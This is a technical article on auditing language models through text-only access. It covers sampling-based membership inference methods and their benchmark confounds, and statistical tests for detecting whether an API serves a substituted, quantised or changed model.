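A question with twice the weight of another and the same noise should get twice as many draws, and a question with a weight near zero should get none. The auditor can reasonably start with 10 to 20 varied questions, estimate their weights in a pilot, then fix the number of draws for each and retrain on new calls.

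### Correcting for measurement error

In a linear regression with one feature, dividing the fitted weight by k/(k + r) undoes the shrinkage that measurement error causes and recovers the weight for the true probability. For logistic regression this correction is only approximate, and it is poor when the noise or the weight is large.

The correction won't improve an audit that uses the same k throughout. With one feature, multiplying the weight by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the items, so the AUROC stays the same. With several features, the correction can make the results worse. A regression trained on noisy frequencies rightly gives less weight to the noisier ones, and the correction would restore their full weight without removing the noise.

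Corrections are useful when the features change between training and use. Suppose an auditor trained a classifier on logprobs and the provider then withdrew them. She can put estimated probabilities in their place, but should first pull each frequency towards the feature's average m:

m + k/(k + r) × (p̂ − m)

With an average of 0.9, r = 35 and ten draws, a frequency of 0.7 becomes 0.86. This is additive smoothing, with the amount fitted to the data instead of chosen in advance. It assumes that the old features and the new counts measure the same probability. If the provider has also switched on hidden reasoning, they measure different probabilities, and she has to collect new labelled data and retrain.

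To see whether paying for more draws would help, the auditor trains and tests the classifier once with five of her ten draws and once with all ten. Suppose the AUROC is 0.66 with five and 0.70 with ten. If the AUROC lost to sampling is proportional to 1/k, doubling the draws halved the loss and gained 0.04. Another 0.04 therefore remains, and exact probabilities would give about 0.74. When k is smaller than r, the loss falls more slowly than 1/k, so this estimate is likely to be too low.

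## Detecting training texts from generated words

Membership inference looks for the extra probability that a model gives to texts from its training data. A single word is weak evidence of it. After "the United", almost any model gives "States" a high probability, whether or not it has seen the article before. Large models also see most training texts only a few times, so the extra probability per word is small, and an auditor has to add it up over the whole text. The basic score for membership inference is the average logprob:

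LL(x) = (1/L) Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here L is the length of the text and x_i is its i-th word. If an interface returned logprobs for a submitted text, one call would give all L terms. With text-only access, the auditor has to estimate each term separately by giving the model the first i − 1 words and counting how often it continues with x_i.

Most of these counts are small, because real texts are full of names, numbers and word choices that a model would rarely predict. If ten words in a 32-word text each have a probability of 0.01, and the auditor takes 100 draws at each position, there is about a 1% chance that all ten words appear. The scores of the missing words then depend on the choice of smoothing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the words the model writes instead.

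### Comparing continuations

SaMIA, the method in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), splits a text into a prefix and a suffix, has the model continue the prefix several times, and measures how much each continuation overlaps with the real suffix. It measures overlap with ROUGE-N, which counts shared sequences of N words, instead of estimating probabilities. A high average overlap suggests that the text was in the training data. In the original tests, SaMIA matched methods that use logprobs and did better on long texts, but the tests used only one dataset.

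Comparing a model's continuation with the original text has a weakness, because one different word can stop the rest from matching. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that reads "Donald Trump is a president". If the model continues "Donald" with "Duck", it will go on to write about a cartoon character, and nothing after that will match. Giving the model the correct words up to each position avoids this, because an error at one position doesn't affect the next.

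PETAL, a method by He and colleagues, asks the model for only one token at each position in the text. It then measures how close in meaning that token is to the real one, using an embedding model, which turns words into vectors that point in similar directions if the words have similar meanings. When the text contains "love", for example, the model probably assigned that word a higher probability if it generated "like" than if it generated "hate".

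To convert similarities into logprobs, PETAL runs the same text through GPT-2 XL, an older open model whose probabilities are available, and fits a straight line that predicts logprob from similarity. The two had an average correlation of 0.765. PETAL then applies this line to the target model's similarities and averages the estimated logprobs. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, it had an AUROC of 0.64 for the open model Pythia-6.9B, the same as the real average logprob.

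That result is less impressive than it looks. As He and colleagues write the algorithm, it fits a new line for each text, and a least-squares line always passes through the averages of its data. PETAL's estimate for a text therefore equals

(average logprob on GPT-2 XL) + slope × (average similarity on the target − average similarity on GPT-2 XL)

The first term doesn't depend on the target model. If a benchmark's members are easier texts than its non-members, PETAL can separate them partly with GPT-2 XL's probabilities.

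*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) returned to repeated sampling with a method called SimMIA, which samples up to 100 next words at each position. Because it works on whole words, the auditor doesn't need to know how the model splits text into tokens. The real word's score, s, is its average similarity to the sampled words. A variant instead uses the real word's smoothed frequency among the samples.

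SimMIA also compares each score with a second one, which it computes after putting several known non-members in front of the text:

SimMIA(x) = −(1/L) Σ_i s(x_i | P, x_1, …, x_(i−1)) / s(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

P is the prefix, which consists of non-members. The idea of adding such a prefix comes from ReCaLL, an earlier method that uses logprobs. Putting unfamiliar text before a member tends to lower its likelihood more than putting the same text before a non-member, perhaps because the unfamiliar text disrupts the model's recall of the member.

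SimMIA's AUROC for Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts was 0.70. It fell to 0.56 when Yi and Li sampled whole continuations instead of single words, and to 0.57 when they left out the comparison with the prefix.

### WPMIA

The newest of these methods is WPMIA, from *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. It estimates the probability of each real word x_i from M sampled words w_1, …, w_M:

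p̂(x_i) = (1/M) Σ_j K(x_i, w_j)

K is a kernel, a function that decides how much credit each sampled word gives to the real one. If K is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, p̂ is simply the sampled frequency. WPMIA instead uses

K(x_i, w) = exp( (cos(x_i, w) − 1) / τ )

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings and τ controls the amount of smoothing. With the default τ of 0.2, an exact match counts as 1, a word with a cosine of 0.8 counts as 0.37, and one with a cosine of 0.5 counts as 0.08. SimMIA's score gives these same two near misses 0.90 and 0.75, so it distinguishes much less between good and poor matches.

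The kernel reduces random error but introduces a bias that more sampling can't remove. If the model always writes "big" where the text says "large", and the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the estimated probability of "large" will be 0.37 however many samples the auditor draws, even if the true probability is almost zero. The kernel's estimates for all possible words can also add up to more than 1. It is best to treat the result as a score that tends to rise with the probability.

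WPMIA then averages the logarithms over the text, using the small constant ε described earlier to avoid zeros:

LL(x) = (1/L) Σ_i ln( ε + p̂(x_i) )

It computes this average three times: LL_0 for the text alone, LL_nm after a prefix of known non-members, and LL_m after a prefix of known members. The final score is

S(x) = (LL_nm − LL_m) / LL_0

Suppose a member has an LL_0 of −3.0, and its log-likelihood falls to −3.6 after non-members and rises to −2.7 after members. Its score is (−3.6 + 2.7)/(−3.0) = 0.30. A non-member with the same LL_0 whose log-likelihood moves to −3.2 and −2.9 has a score of 0.10.

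WPMIA averages over the text before dividing, whereas SimMIA divides word by word. A predictable word has a logprob near zero, so dividing by it can produce a very large ratio that outweighs those of the other words. With word-by-word division, WPMIA's AUROC for Pythia-6.9B fell to about 0.5.

The paper compares the methods on WikiMIA, using four open models released in 2022 and 2023. These are the average AUROCs for texts of three lengths:

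| Method | What it needs | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logprob | Logprobs | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.671 |
| ReCaLL | Logprobs, known non-members | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| SaMIA | Text | 0.575 | 0.641 | 0.656 |
| PETAL | Text, token boundaries | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.665 |
| SimMIA, similarity | Text, known non-members | 0.724 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| SimMIA, exact match | Text, known non-members | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
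| WPMIA | Text, known members and non-members | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.817 |

WPMIA is the best text-only method here and comes close to ReCaLL, but the prefixes account for most of its performance. For Pythia-6.9B, the sampled likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, depending on text length. Adding the non-member prefix raised this to about 0.76, and adding the member prefix raised it to about 0.85.

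### What sampling costs

The table makes sampling look almost free, but WPMIA has an advantage over ReCaLL because it also uses known members. A fairer comparison keeps the formula the same and changes only the source of the probabilities. ReCaLL's score is the ratio LL_nm/LL_0, which the WPMIA paper also computes from samples as an intermediate step. For Pythia-6.9B, with 100 samples per word:

| Score | Source of probabilities | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words |
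|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL_0 | Logprobs | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| LL_0 | Samples with kernel | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| LL_nm / LL_0 | Logprobs | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.874 |
| LL_nm / LL_0 | Samples with kernel | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.762 |

Sampling loses three to five points without a prefix and 11 to 13 points with one. Without a prefix, the logprob score was only 10 to 15 points above guessing, so the loss there is between a fifth and almost half of the useful signal. The kernel doesn't help without a prefix, where plain exact matching did slightly better at every length, with AUROCs of 0.599, 0.580 and 0.651.

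The drop in AUROC can be much larger on other models. For LLaMA-13B on 128-word texts, ReCaLL had an AUROC of 0.91 and WPMIA 0.67. For Qwen3-8B on a newer benchmark, with ten samples per word, the figures were 0.91 and 0.66. Yi and Li also tested a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, on which SimMIA had an AUROC of 0.853 from text alone and 0.937 with the logprobs the interface returned.

More samples recover some of the loss. For Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts, WPMIA's average AUROC over five runs rose from 0.68 with ten samples per word to 0.81 with 50, 0.83 with 70 and 0.84 with 100. The gains level off after about 70. With 20 samples, the five runs averaged 0.72, but *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports 0.81 in a separate comparison using the same number of samples, model and texts. An auditor should therefore run a pilot before relying on either result.

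At 100 samples, a 32-word text takes 32 words × 3 contexts × 100 samples = 9,600 calls. A 1,000-word article would take 300,000. An interface that returned logprobs for submitted text would need only three calls for a text of either length. Hidden reasoning raises the cost. If Claude Opus 5 generated 200 reasoning tokens before each word, the output for one 32-word text would cost about $48.

For commercial models, the researchers cut sampling to ten draws per word. The whole test still took about 237,000 calls and cost $266.80 on GPT-5-Chat, $240.70 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78.00 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chat models don't simply continue a text, so a system prompt told them to return only the next word or punctuation mark. The samples therefore reflect how each model follows that instruction, and the word frequencies may differ from the probabilities it learned in training.

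WPMIA's AUROC was 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 for Gemini and 0.663 for Claude. The test included only 113 members and 113 non-members, so the figure for Claude has a margin of error of about ±0.07. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, WPMIA detected 22% of the members for Claude. If one in ten candidate texts is a member, only about a third of the texts flagged at that threshold will be members.

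The results for commercial models are also hard to reproduce. Yi and Li reported an AUROC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the WPMIA researchers got 0.605 when they ran SimMIA on the same benchmark. For GPT-5-Chat, the figure rose from 0.757 to 0.833. A different random choice of texts could not easily explain a drop of 0.26. The model, its settings or the code may have changed, and only the provider can check whether the model did.

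### Pooling many texts

The noise that makes a verdict on one text unreliable matters much less in a test that combines thousands of texts. The provenance test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* relies on this. Models memorize recent training data better than older data, so a developer can take examples from her own training run, measure the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlate these likelihoods with the order in which she trained on the examples. If she shuffled the data before training and the suspect model is independent of hers, the expected correlation is zero, so differences in the texts' dates or topics can't cause a false alarm.

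With real logprobs, this test gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It also suggested that one widely used Pythia model was mislabeled, because the model's likelihoods followed the order of a different training set from the one in its documentation.

The correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but detectable because the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of texts. In the OLMo-7B experiment described earlier, the p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with one sample per prefix, 6 × 10⁻⁷ with four and 6 × 10⁻⁶ with 16. All three are strong evidence, and 16 samples did no better than four.

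With three million prefixes, the p-value from single draws implies a correlation with training order of only about 0.002. The developer could learn almost nothing from one example's likelihood about when her model trained on it. But sampling errors are unrelated to training order, so they average out over millions of examples, while the small real effect remains.

A rough calculation shows why single draws are so efficient. If the estimates correlate with the true values at r, the measured effect shrinks to about r times its original size, and the test needs 1/r² times as many texts to compensate. Single draws had an r of 0.71, so they need twice as many texts at one call each, or about two calls for each text in the original test. Sixteen draws had an r of 0.92, so they need 1.2 times as many texts at 16 calls each, or about 19 calls for each original text. Single draws therefore give the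 developer the same evidence for about a tenth of the price.

Pooling texts can also help with ordinary membership inference. Suppose a score separates members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.60 and is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. The score is nearly useless for judging one text, but an auditor who compares the average scores of about 120 suspected members and 120 comparable non-members has an 80% chance of detecting a difference. If sampling noise not included in the 0.60 figure doubled the score's variance, the auditor would need about 245 texts in each group.

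A newspaper with an archive could run a test that pools many texts, but someone with only one article could not. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that existing text-only methods judge one text at a time. It proposes testing for entities instead, which it describes as closer to real privacy and copyright disputes. In any pooled comparison, the non-members must be comparable to the suspected members, because pooling will make a small difference in topic statistically significant, just as it does with a small effect of training.

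### Dates and topics in the benchmarks

WikiMIA's members describe events from before the models' training ended, and its non-members describe later events, so a classifier can separate them without any information about what the model has memorised. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) trained a classifier that used only which words each text contained and never queried a language model. This "blind" classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on WikiMIA, higher than any average in the table above. According to Maricato's summary of earlier work by Das and colleagues, blind classifiers beat the best membership tests on eight benchmarks.

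The benchmark for the commercial models has an even wider gap between the dates of its members and non-members. Yi and Li took the members from events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016 and the non-members from events added between March and September 2025. Neither their comparison nor WPMIA's includes a blind classifier. A model whose training ended in 2024 would probably assign lower probability to the 2025 texts than to the older ones, even if it had never seen the older ones.

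He and colleagues found another sign of the problem when they tried to correct for the difficulty of each text. They subtracted the target model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, from GPT-2 XL's. For Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, this reduced the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.50. Such a drop would be expected if the members were simply easier texts for both models, though the subtraction also adds noise.

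He et al. defend WikiMIA on the grounds that separating training texts from later texts has practical uses. It is useful to an auditor who wants to know roughly when a model's training data ends, but not to one who wants to know whether the model trained on a particular article from 2019, because the relevant comparison is with other articles from 2019. An auditor who only wants to know whether a text is old enough to have been in the training data can check its date.

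He and colleagues, Yi and Li, and the WPMIA researchers also tested their methods on MIMIR, a benchmark that takes members from the training part of the Pile, a large text collection, and non-members from its test part, so the two groups have no deliberate date gap. The advantage of prefixes disappears on this benchmark. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, WPMIA had an AUROC of 0.655 for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 0.664 for the plain average logprob. Averaged over all seven subjects, the figures were 0.731 and 0.744. This strongly suggests that the large gains from prefixes on WikiMIA came mostly from differences in date or topic.

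Even MIMIR has such differences. The version used for these results leaves out non-members that share many seven-word sequences with the training data, which can make the remaining non-members unusual. Between the smallest Pythia model and one about 40 times larger, the AUROC of the average logprob fell from 0.95 to 0.93 on maths problems and from 0.79 to 0.78 on biomedical papers. Larger models memorise more, so these scores should have risen if memorisation explained them.

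Maricato used a version of MIMIR with a looser filter, where the blind classifier still had an AUROC of 0.646. Adding the best score from sampled continuations raised the AUROC by 0.009 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.024). These scores measured overlap between longer continuations, as SaMIA does. WPMIA's word-by-word estimates might add more, but there is no good evidence of this because no one has yet added them to a blind classifier.

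WPMIA's dependence on prefixes is also a practical problem, because an auditor has to know some members and non-members before she can find others. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts, using seven texts in each prefix:

| Prefixes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.848 |
| One text swapped between the two groups | 0.798 |
| Three texts swapped | 0.487 |
| Correct labels, but from GitHub | 0.565 |
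| Synthetic texts | 0.753 |

With three wrong texts in each prefix, WPMIA does no better than guessing. The GitHub result is more worrying because all 14 labels were correct. It suggests that the prefixes help mainly when they resemble the test texts, which would also happen if the method were detecting dates or topics. Yi and Li likewise found that SimMIA did best with prefixes similar to the text. On 32-word texts, its AUROC was 0.78 with those prefixes and 0.58 with the least similar ones.

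For outside auditors, the WPMIA paper suggests using texts from after the model's cutoff as non-members and well-known older sources as likely members. This is sensible if no better information is available, but the two groups then differ in date as well as in likely membership. An auditor who tries it should at least train a blind classifier, which uses the texts but not the model, on the same two groups. If it separates them as well as WPMIA does, her result is not evidence about the training data.

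Maricato proposes looking for text that the model could hardly have produced without training on it. He took 500 documents from the Pile, each containing an email address or phone number, gave the model the text just before the address or number, and sampled 32 continuations. He counted a leak if the exact address or number appeared in at least one continuation but not after an unrelated prefix. Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of the 500, or 16.6%. The rate was 35.8% for code and similar files and 12.1% for prose.

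This test takes only 64 calls per document, including the control, and a blind classifier can't reproduce its results. But the control doesn't rule out every way the model could produce the email address without having trained on the document. If the prefix contains a person's name and employer, the model may work out the address from the usual pattern, so the auditor should also test documents from outside the training data. The address may also have appeared in a different training document. A negative result is only weak evidence that a document wasn't in the training data, since all 500 documents tested were in it and more than four in five showed no leak.

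## Checking which model an interface serves

A customer who pays for a named model sees only the replies, so the provider could be running a smaller model, a version with extra training or a hidden system prompt, or a compressed copy. Compression is usually done by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and computing time, so a provider has a reason to do it without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a less suspicious reason for substitution, that a busy provider may pass requests to another variant of the model.

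The auditor collects one sample of replies from the interface and one from a reference, then tests whether both could come from the same distribution. The reference can be her own copy of an open-weight model, the developer's official interface if she is checking a reseller, or the same interface a month earlier. She needs one conclusion about the whole interface, so she can combine as many replies as she can pay for, as in the provenance test based on training order.

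### Model Equality Testing

The standard text-only test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. In its main version it works like this:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. At temperature 1, draw 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from the reference and 250 from the interface, about ten per prompt.
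3. For each pair of completions of the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts within the reference sample (A), within the interface sample (B) and between the two samples (C). The test statistic is A + B − 2C.
5. Shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

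The statistic used to compare completions is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose each completion is a single token, "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a probability of 0.9 in the reference and 0.8 at the interface. Two reference replies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two interface replies with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.74. The statistic is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, which is the squared difference for "yes" (0.1²) plus the squared difference for "no" (0.1²). With 50-token completions, the test adds up these squared differences over all 50 positions.

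The test can miss differences in which words appear together. If one model writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and another writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, every word has the same frequency at every position under both models, so the expected statistic is zero.

Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% and tried the test on quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. If two models split text into tokens differently, the auditor has to compare characters instead. With characters, the test still detected every swap between model families, but its power fell to 75% when distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B.

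In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's completions for that model were also less varied than the reference completions, so the cause could be either a lower temperature than requested or a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

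### Cheaper checks and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tried several simpler checks, and none could detect quantisation. In earlier work, text classifiers had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, but they scored between 48% and 52% at distinguishing quantised copies from their originals, where guessing gives 50%. When asked for its identity, a model usually gave its model family and developer. It answered direct questions about its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make it claim another identity.

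Benchmark scores change too little to reliably reveal that a provider is serving a quantised model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. If every answer were an independent draw, an auditor would need about 247,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, but MMLU has only about 14,000 questions. Comparing the two models question by question would reduce the number of answers needed, but a provider's undisclosed temperature setting could easily shift the score by as much as quantisation does.

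A provider can also send only some requests to the substitute. If the substitute handles a share q of the traffic, every difference in the observed probabilities is multiplied by q, and the required number of draws by 1/q². At 20%, the auditor needs 25 times as many draws. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of 8-bit completions into the output of a large Llama model, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when all the completions came from the 8-bit version. These results are far below the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, so that figure may not hold for an auditor's own model and prompts.

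### One call per prompt

An auditor with a copy of the model can use the copy's probabilities to judge replies from the interface. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts once to the interface and 100 times to the local copy. At each position in a reply, they rank all possible tokens by the local copy's probabilities, with the most likely token ranked 1. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so less likely tokens raise the score.

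For each prompt, they then compute the share of local replies that score lower than the interface's reply, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the interface serves a model that often produces words to which the reference model gives low probability, too many percentiles will be near 1. If it samples at a lower temperature than claimed, too many will be near 0.

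The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the n percentiles, sorted from lowest to highest as r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, are from being evenly spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

At the 5% level, the test rejects when ω² exceeds about 0.46. If 100 percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, ω² would be about 1.33 and the auditor would reject. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, ω² would be 0.33 and the interface would pass.

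Zhu and colleagues compared this method with Model Equality Testing, giving each 100 calls to the interface. They averaged each method's power over different shares of substituted requests, from none to all. A test that raised alarms only at its 5% false-alarm rate, whatever the share, would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
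| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests detect a hidden jailbreak prompt easily and 4-bit copies fairly often, but 100 calls are far too few to detect 8-bit copies. The rank test's main advantage is that it never repeats a prompt, so the auditor can use ordinary user questions. Its main drawback is that she has to generate 10,000 replies on her own hardware.

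### Tracking logprobs

Logprobs make small changes much easier to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its list of top logprobs. Because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier, the logprobs vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers collect ten lists before the suspected change and ten after it. If a token is missing from a list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list. They average each token's logprob over the ten calls and compute

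S = (1/V) Σ_i | ā_i − b̄_i |

where V is the number of different tokens seen, and ā_i and b̄_i are token i's averages before and after. Shuffling the 20 lists gives a p-value.

The comparison used 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. The AUROC was 0.915 for logprob tracking and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. AUROC here is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. Model Equality Testing, which uses only text, scored low partly because many of the alterations were tiny. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 for logprob tracking and $146 for Model Equality Testing.

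The team then tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. Those that did included all of xAI's available models, but xAI has since dropped logprobs from its newer ones.

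### How many draws a small change takes

Suppose an auditor without logprobs counts one answer to one prompt, and its probability changes from p₁ to p₂. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of draws she needs from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection to 80%. For a change from 0.50 to 0.51, n is about 39,000. If the reference is a local copy, she can read its exact probability and needs only about 19,600 draws, all from the interface. She could detect the same change from a single logprob if the server's noise were small enough.

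Longer completions reduce the number of calls. If each of 50 tokens carried as much separate evidence as that one answer, about 785 completions from each model would be enough. The auditor would still pay for about 39,000 output tokens, but for far fewer copies of the prompt. To benefit fully, she would also need a test that uses all the evidence in each completion. Tests that look for identical completions quickly lose power as the text gets longer, because almost no two completions match. Gao and colleagues found that comparing completions position by position worked best.

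Pooling over prompts helps because a change in the model affects some prompts much more than others. If the tested output's probability shifted by the same 0.01 on every prompt, spreading the draws over 25 prompts would not reduce the number needed. But if it shifts from 0.50 to 0.70 on one of the 25, the auditor can detect the change with far fewer draws. She doesn't know which prompt it is, so she tests all 25, each at a significance level of 0.2% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This takes about 178 draws per prompt, or 4,450 in total from each model, compared with 39,000 for a single prompt with a shift of 0.01.

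### Near-tied prompts

The largest savings come from choosing prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely and then lowering the temperature. A change from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 0 to 0.04. At temperature T, this difference becomes 0.04/T:

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Draws from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 39,000 |
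| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 395 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.98 | About 10 |

When the most likely tokens aren't tied, lowering the temperature makes detection harder. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the less likely one appears about once in 3.5 billion draws at a temperature of 0.1, so the auditor sees the same answer before and after the change.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove the general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change in the weights disappears if a single token is most likely, but grows without limit if two or more are tied for most likely. The proof excludes the rare changes that leave the tie intact. Exact ties should almost never occur, but they occur regularly in practice, probably because of the same rounding and batching effects.

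The B3IT method looks for ties by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three draws reveal a perfect two-way tie 75% of the time. The auditor samples the chosen prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks five of them with three draws each. If a prompt that used to give two answers now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

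A single prompt would be unreliable, because three draws from an unchanged two-way tie all agree 25% of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. An auditor who tested every hour would still get around nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to require a change to persist before counting it. In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

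On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9. The best other text-only method, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.61 on the same budget and needed about 30 times as much to reach 0.88. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.9 would correspond to a power of only about 57% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.61 to a power of 11%. Repeated checks would raise the power. In the same tests, five prompts with ten draws each did better than one prompt with 50, which supports pooling across prompts.

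The researchers found near-tied prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, in which the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

B3IT doesn't suit the models with the most restrictive interfaces. An auditor can't lower the temperature on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and hidden reasoning conceals the first generated token, which is why B3IT failed on two endpoints. Choosing balanced prompts still helps at a temperature of 1 if the model answers without reasoning, because the same change in log-odds that takes 39,000 draws to detect when an answer's probability is 0.50 takes about 110,000 at 0.90 and about a million at 0.99.

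### Follow-up questions as a fingerprint

Sam and colleagues identified models using the features from QueRE, which are the probabilities that a model answers "yes" to about 50 follow-up questions. In one test, a classifier distinguished GPT-4o mini from GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 with an AUROC of 0.998 on both datasets. In another, a classifier distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same Llama model, scoring 0.99 for the 3B model and 0.97 for the 8B. Both tests used exact probabilities, and the team tried sampling only in their experiment on predicting correct answers.

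The first result would probably hold with sampled answers, because different models often describe themselves very differently. If one model answers "yes" to each of five questions with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.2, a majority vote over one reply to each question would pick the right model 94% of the time. However, the classifier only learns to tell GPT-4o mini from the three alternatives in its training data, and a provider might be serving a different model.

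The second result almost certainly wouldn't hold at ten draws per question. Suppose, generously, that quantisation changes each of 50 probabilities from 0.90 to 0.91, that the classifier is given the direction of each change, and that the probabilities don't vary between items. The standard error of each frequency is 0.095, more than nine times the change. Even with 50 independent questions, the AUROC would be only about 0.70. With 100 draws per question it would be 0.95, but only 0.57 if the change were 0.001.

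These figures are for judging a single item. Under the same assumptions, an auditor who pools her replies across items would need about 14,000 draws from each version to detect a change of 0.01 with 80% power, and 1.4 million to detect a change of 0.001. At the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier, with no reasoning, those draws would cost about $22 and $2,150 per version, respectively. So whether sampling can detect 16-bit weights depends on how much they change the probabilities, which Sam and colleagues don't report.

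The original result is also odd because the classifier detected rounding to 16 bits almost as easily as rounding to 4 bits (0.97 and 0.98 for the 8B model), even though 16-bit rounding changes the weights far less. It may have learned some other consistent difference between the runs, such as the software that ran each version. Comparing two runs of the same 32-bit model on different hardware or software would test this, but Sam and colleagues report no such control.

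### References and false alarms

All of these tests depend on the reference they compare against. With a closed model, the auditor can only compare one interface with another, or with its own earlier outputs. If the developer had served, from the first day, a weaker model than it advertised, a test for changes would never reveal it.

Resellers of closed models are easier to check, because the official interface can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing in this way on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. At one, the outputs sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on a maths and a science benchmark. An auditor could buy 250 completions of 50 tokens from the official Claude Opus 5 interface for less than $2, even with 200 tokens of reasoning before each. But a seller that serves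 the real model with a different system prompt or reasoning level would also fail the test, so the auditor has to match those settings first.

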